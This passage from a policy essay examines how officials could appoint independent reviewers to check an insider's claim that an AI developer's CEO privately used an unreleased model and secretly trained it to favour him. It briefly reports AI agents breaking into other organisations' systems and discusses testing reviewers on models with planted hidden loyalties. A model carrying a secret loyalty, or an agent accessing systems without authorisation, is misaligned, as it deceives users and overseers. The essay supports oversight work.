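| Access | The reviewer collects evidence directly, and a second expert repeats part of the work | Facebook's assessors could rely on management's statements. Engineers rechecked the Gujarat auditors' readings. |
| Right to report | The reviewer sends the full report to the attorney general without the developer's approval | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. |

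Only the Gujarat trial provides experimental evidence, and it tested selection, pay and rechecking together. The evidence for the other conditions comes from single cases, whose results could have many other explanations.

The old system in Gujarat also shows that reporting to the regulator and rotating auditors achieve little by themselves. Auditors already sent their reports to the regulator, and plants had to change auditors every few years, yet the auditors still reported falsely. A right to report doesn't help if the reviewer has a strong incentive to lie. Frequent rotation could do harm at an AI developer, because a new reviewer might need weeks to learn the company's systems. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about financial auditors, who need time to understand a client's books.

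Some of the conditions are in tension. A reviewer who is hard to remove is well protected from the developer, but can also abuse the position, as Apple thought Bromwich did. A narrow order and a cap on the total cost would limit the harm from such abuse without making the reviewer easier to remove. The Justice Department's 2025 limits on monitors' fees are a partial solution, but they also let prosecutors stop work between phases.

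A fixed fee instead tempts the reviewer to do as little as possible. To counter this, a second expert could repeat a random fifth of the log searches and model tests, without the first reviewer knowing in advance which ones. This would catch carelessness and invented results, but not false records supplied by the developer.

Gujarat's accuracy bonuses would be harder to copy, because usually nobody would know the right answer. Paying extra for confirmed accusations would be worse than paying no bonus. Instead, an appointing authority could test reviewers beforehand by asking them to examine a set of models, some with planted loyalties and some without, much as Marks and colleagues tested their four teams.

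Such a test would need to be large. A reviewer who found 7 of 10 planted loyalties might have a true detection rate from about 35% to 93%. To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer wrongly accuses fewer than 5% of innocent developers, the test would need about 59 clean models and no false accusations. Testing a method, then checking that each reviewer can apply it properly, would take less work than fully testing every reviewer.

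Several of the same conditions would protect the reviewer from the attorney general. Prosecutors can be tempted to favour their friends. Chris Christie, then a federal prosecutor, chose John Ashcroft as a monitor in 2007 after working under him at the Justice Department. A random draw would prevent an attorney general from picking a friend or a reviewer known for confirming accusations. The attorney general should also have no power to withhold the fee over a disappointing report.

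### The shortage of AI specialists

Random selection works only if there are several suitable people to choose from, but few people without ties to a leading developer know enough about how it trains its models. A former employee of the accused developer might still own its shares or have friends there. A former employee of a competitor might know the technology just as well but be glad to see the accused developer in trouble.

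Independent evaluators have ties of their own, as METR's critics point out. Permission to work inside a company can also influence a reviewer, much as a fee can. By November 2026 METR had arrangements with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so if an accusation arose at either company, the outsiders who knew its systems best could lose access by confirming the accusation.

Finding independent reviewers looks less hopeless if the attorney general divides up the work. The engineer's allegation of private use is mostly a matter for computer forensics specialists, who recover deleted files and compare access logs. They work for banks, police forces and law firms, and many have never had ties to an AI developer. Only the allegation about training needs someone who understands how training data changes a model's behaviour.

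A forensic investigator could therefore lead a team, control the evidence and write the report. One or two AI specialists would answer to the investigator, disclose their ties and record their tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. These records would make a biased judgement easier to spot, though an investigator with no background in AI might not notice that a specialist had left out the most revealing test.

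The appointing authority could also assemble a panel of qualified people before any accusation arrived. When a developer was accused, the authority could exclude panel members with close ties to it, then draw a reviewer by lot from the rest. University researchers and staff of government AI institutes could join the panel if they had recent experience with large models. A panel of three would be too small, because a developer could build relationships with all three. Even a larger panel might have nobody suitable to review a particular company.

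Strict rules on later employment, like those proposed for Google's technical committee, would shrink the pool further. The fund that paid for the inspection could also pay reviewers for the year when they couldn't join an AI company. For an inspection lasting a few weeks, this might cost more than the inspection, but it would probably attract better candidates than asking specialists to bear the loss.

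## Who could appoint a reviewer of an AI developer

The fifth premise of the argument for interim review is that someone has the authority to appoint a reviewer. As of December 2026, US officials can demand a developer's records on little more than suspicion. But no US statute clearly lets them send in an outside specialist to test an unreleased model without first filing a lawsuit. The European Commission has a power closer to the one required in the engineer's case, though that power mainly covers models already on the market.

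### Suing first and asking for an interim order

An attorney general can sue a developer and ask the judge for an order that applies until the trial. Florida has tried this against OpenAI. It sued the company and Altman on 1 June 2026 under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

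On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the state court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). His motion cited the Hugging Face attack, attempted hacks of US government websites and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. It also cited press reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of them not known to have caused harm (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". The court does not appear to have ruled.

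Uthmeier asked for a halt to development, which is far more drastic than an inspection. A judge who thought this went too far could appoint a reviewer instead, much as Justice Engoron appointed a monitor for the Trump Organization. But Uthmeier could point to incidents that OpenAI had disclosed, while the developer in the engineer's case denies everything. Judges usually grant this kind of order only if the attorney general shows that he will probably win, and one employee's statement is unlikely to meet that standard. Florida's request also came almost four months after its lawsuit, and both were public.

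### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices without suing anyone. Its main tool is the civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that can require documents, physical items, written answers and testimony. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that the FTC can investigate on mere suspicion, or "even just because it wants assurance" that a company is obeying the law.

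A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand. If the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal judge to enforce it. Under *Morton Salt*, the judge checks that the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is reasonably specific, and the information is relevant. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company probably broke the law. This standard is good support for the first premise, since it lets officials see a company's private records on much weaker evidence than they would need for a finding.

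The FTC is already using this power on AI developers. It opened an inquiry in summer 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each on 14 October. The demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Twelve days later, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

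The engineer's second allegation might fall within the FTC's remit if the developer had sold the altered model to customers as impartial. The first is harder to bring within it, because a chief executive who secretly drafts speeches with the company's model hasn't obviously deceived a consumer. The FTC can also use its demands to get records and witnesses, but not access to a working model. It could hire a specialist to study the records, but the specialist would see only what the developer had handed over.

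### State attorneys general and the new AI laws

The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, which gives them extra authority over OpenAI because it began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public purpose as well as profit. Under the terms of that agreement, OpenAI's nonprofit keeps control of the business, and the nonprofit's safety committee can stop the release of a model. When directors decide safety questions, they must put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' returns.

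These terms rely on OpenAI's own committee to check compliance. They would help an attorney general who already had evidence that OpenAI had broken its promises, but they don't provide an outside inspector or apply to other developers.

Shareholders of Delaware companies, which include many AI developers, can also inspect company records if they show a "credible basis" to suspect wrongdoing, which is a low standard. But Delaware narrowed this right in 2025, and it now mostly covers formal documents such as board minutes, where secret training runs are unlikely to appear.

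California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest rules cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, report serious safety incidents to the state, and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. If an employee accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share the report with that person. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

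SB 53 mostly covers catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Neither of the engineer's allegations clearly involves such a risk. The attorney general might still have a case if the developer had broken its own framework, which must explain how the developer protects unreleased models from unauthorised changes, including changes by insiders. The chief executive would probably reply that their own approval made the change authorised.

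California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, doesn't require developers to admit an outside auditor. New York's RAISE Act doesn't either, in the form its governor approved. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI regulation elsewhere in the US and abroad.

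### Negotiating an auditor, as the states did with Meta

An attorney general who can't compel an inspection may be able to negotiate one in a settlement. In August 2026, Meta agreed to a $17 billion settlement with US states over claims that Instagram and Facebook are addictive to minors. An independent auditor, working with a bipartisan committee of six attorneys general, will decide whether Meta is complying, according to *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (Swift, 2026). New Mexico had won a court order against Meta earlier that month but could not get the same enforcement terms.

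The comparison with New Mexico suggests that a company may agree to more oversight than a judge would impose. But Meta had a strong reason to settle. A large group of states had sued it in October 2023, so the auditor came almost three years into the dispute.

In the engineer's case, an attorney general could offer the developer a smaller deal before suing. The developer would let in a reviewer for a few weeks, and the attorney general would keep the matter confidential and hold off on a lawsuit. An innocent company would have good reason to accept, since the alternative might be a public complaint. The offer should go to directors who don't depend on the chief executive, because a guilty chief executive would have good reason to refuse it. If the directors refused, that wouldn't prove wrongdoing, since even an innocent company may want to protect its trade secrets.

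### The EU's power to evaluate models

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission examine general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission does this through its AI Office, and gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Three articles matter most:

- Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying.
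- Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work and can request access to the model, including its source code.
- Article 90 lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert can lead to an evaluation.

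None of these steps requires a finding that the developer broke the law. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €50 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

An EU law amending the Act came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the deadlines for high-risk AI systems and clarified the AI Office's enforcement powers, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026).

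The engineer could report to the AI Office through an anonymous channel the Commission opened in November 2025. If the developer had released the altered model in Europe, a secret bias towards its chief executive might count as a systemic risk, especially if millions of people used the model for political information. The panel could then issue an alert, and the Commission could appoint an expert to run the tests a reviewer would need.

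The Act would help much less with the allegation of private use. It generally doesn't cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the engineer says the chief executive used an unreleased model. Article 92 also gives no power to enter the developer's offices. An expert could use the article to look for a bias in the model, but would probably have trouble getting the chief executive's messages or access logs.

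### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
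2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The committee could help the engineer by sending the outside auditor to look into the accusation the same day, without a lawsuit or publicity. But the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. The auditor's job is to check the company's controls, and nobody outside the company can order the committee to act. If the chief executive controlled the board, the committee might not be independent in practice.

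Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The text leaves open the possibility that the measures could become law.

### Proposals for a federal law

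Congress has made little progress. Senate negotiators spent September on a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Republicans also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Senator Mark Warner, whose own AI safety bill failed after a Republican objection, promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

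A single senator can usually stop a bill on the fast track, so these defeats don't show how a full vote would go. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also notes that Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. A law that overrode state rules could still leave the engineer worse off if it removed state powers without giving a federal official the power to inspect.

Anthropic had already called for federal legislation in June. Anthropic's framework (2026) would require developers to engage external evaluators and answer to the government. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that officials should be able to block dangerous models, but warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power".

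Amodei went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside every leading developer, and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. Anthropic can currently ask METR to leave, and mandatory evaluators would remove this weakness, one of the main ones in METR's position there. The evaluators would help the engineer only if the law also let them investigate accusations against executives.

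People outside Anthropic received the plan coolly, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported that Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules for its own benefit. In October he had objected that a bill written by Anthropic would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, because it treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model (*Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 24/7 Wall St., 2026).

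Sacks is right that a small competitor would find outside evaluators harder to afford than Anthropic, which already hosts them. But this is mainly an objection to the plan's threshold. SB 53 sets its computing-power threshold ten times higher and adds a revenue test to its strictest rules, which would spare most start-ups. The objection is weaker against inspecting a few very large companies. The plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own training.

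Another proposal would copy FINRA, the private body that supervises US stockbrokers under the SEC. In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suggested an industry-funded body of this kind to test models before release, and the Treasury Secretary reportedly helped develop a similar plan, according to Faegre Drinker. FINRA can demand records and testimony from its members and suspend those that refuse. An AI equivalent could inspect a developer based on an insider's allegation, but it would need to be independent of the companies that funded it.

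### The routes compared

| Route | Who can start it | Evidence needed | Can the developer refuse? | Access before a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit with an interim order | An attorney general | Usually, that the attorney general will probably win | Not once a judge orders it, though it can appeal | Whatever the judge orders |
| FTC demand | The FTC | Suspicion | Only until a judge enforces the demand | Records and testimony |
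| SB 53 or the RAISE Act | The developer reports, and the state can sue | Evidence of a violation, if the state sues | There is no outside inspection to refuse | None |
| Negotiated auditor | An attorney general and the company | Enough to persuade the company to sign | Yes | Whatever the company accepts |
| EU model evaluation | The European Commission | Insufficient information from the developer, or a possible systemic risk | It can, but risks a large fine | The model and its source code |
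| White House accord | The developer | None | Yes | Whatever the company allows |

### Political misuse

An official with the power to appoint reviewers could use it to harass a disliked developer with repeated inspections, or could protect a favored developer by ignoring accusations against it.

The FTC's inquiry shows how hard it can be to tell proper enforcement from harassment. Trump removed the agency's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force. The FTC sent its demands for testimony on the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors. Curi (2026) wrote in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that this focus appeared to confirm Anthropic's warning to investors that it would face disproportionate government scrutiny.

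The FTC also had a good reason to investigate Anthropic, which had disclosed that its models broke into other organisations' systems. The FTC sent OpenAI similar demands for documents, and told Curi that people at other AI companies had received demands to testify. The timing is suspicious but doesn't show that the FTC chose its target for political reasons.

Officials who protect an ally are harder to catch because they leave no order for a court to review. The Justice Department's retreat from corporate monitors shows how quickly an administration can lose interest in oversight, whatever its reasons. The engineer's accusation is particularly sensitive because it concerns political use of a model, and the chief executive might have been helping the party of the attorney general who has to decide whether to inspect.

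### Judges, panels and appeals

One safeguard is to have a judge choose the reviewer. The US tried this for investigations of senior officials. Under a 1978 law, the Attorney General had to make a preliminary inquiry into serious accusations. If there were reasonable grounds to go further, the Attorney General had to ask three judges to appoint an independent counsel. The judges also defined the scope of the investigation. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988).

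The independent counsel system made it harder for an Attorney General to protect colleagues, but it didn't take politics out of the investigations. A panel of judges appointed Kenneth Starr in 1994 to investigate President Clinton's involvement in a property deal. By 1998 Starr had permission to expand his investigation and was looking into Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky. Congress let the law lapse in 1999. An interim review should be less vulnerable to this, because the judge could limit it to one accusation and a few weeks.

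Judges can also approve bad applications if they hear only one side. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. Judges had approved all four. The court that handles such applications can appoint an outside lawyer to argue the other side, and a judge considering a secret inspection of a developer could do the same.

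A pre-approved panel would also make favouritism harder. According to Lau and colleagues, California passed two laws in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, which create state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Panel members could be drawn from these systems, although certification alone doesn't give an evaluator the right to enter a company. Whoever runs the list could keep out critics, so the criteria should be public and rejected candidates should be able to appeal.

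Appeals protect developers as well. After the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, the company went to court, and Law360's list of filings includes an order granting a preliminary injunction. A developer should have the same chance to challenge the reviewer, scope and reasons for an inspection, but the appeal shouldn't delay the preservation of evidence.

Ordinary appeals rarely help when an official refuses to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review a federal agency's decision not to enforce the law. A legislature could let the engineer ask a judge to order the inspection if the attorney general had done nothing after, say, 30 days. The judge would need enough evidence to screen out complaints motivated by a grudge, such as a sworn statement and one supporting document.

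Giving several officials the power to start an inspection would also help, since a chief executive would be unlikely to have friends in every office. But it would increase the risk of repeated inspections, so a court should be able to combine requests about the same accusation. Meta's committee of six attorneys general from both parties is another option. It makes a partisan inspection less likely but gives more people a chance to leak or delay.

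### Taking the engineer's accusation to California

The most promising route under current US law probably starts with the California attorney general, if the developer is based in California. If the engineer brings the attorney general a sworn statement and a copied log entry, California's general whistleblower law would protect the engineer from retaliation for reporting a reasonably suspected violation of the law. SB 53's whistleblower protection might not apply, because it mainly covers staff who manage the risk of serious safety incidents.

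The attorney general would then need a possible violation to investigate. If the model's work went to a candidate, it might count as an unreported campaign contribution. If the developer sold the altered model as impartial, it might have deceived its customers. If neither happened, the inquiry could end at that point, even if the engineer was telling the truth.

If the attorney general had a legal basis, they could send the developer's independent directors a demand to preserve the logs and every saved version of the model. The same letter could offer a short, confidential inspection by a reviewer acceptable to both sides. If the directors accepted, the reviewer could run the model and search the training data within days, without a public accusation.

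If they refused, the attorney general could issue subpoenas without suing. California law lets investigators inspect and copy records, take testimony and demand physical items. With narrow exceptions, investigators commit a crime if they reveal private business information from the inquiry. As with the FTC, a court would enforce a relevant and reasonably specific demand without requiring proof of wrongdoing. The attorney general could hire a forensic specialist to examine the logs, job records and messages the developer produced. If those records were genuine, this could be enough to confirm the private use.

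California's subpoena power covers existing records and items, but it doesn't clearly let an outside specialist work inside the developer's systems, run an unreleased model or repeat part of its training. The developer could also insist on choosing what to produce, as California alleges OpenAI did. The attorney general could ask a court to enforce the subpoena, but that dispute might become public.

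If the developer objected to a reviewer, the attorney general would have to sue and persuade a judge to order the developer to admit one before trial. That would normally require a public accusation and strong evidence, and the evidence the attorney general lacked would still be on the developer's computers.
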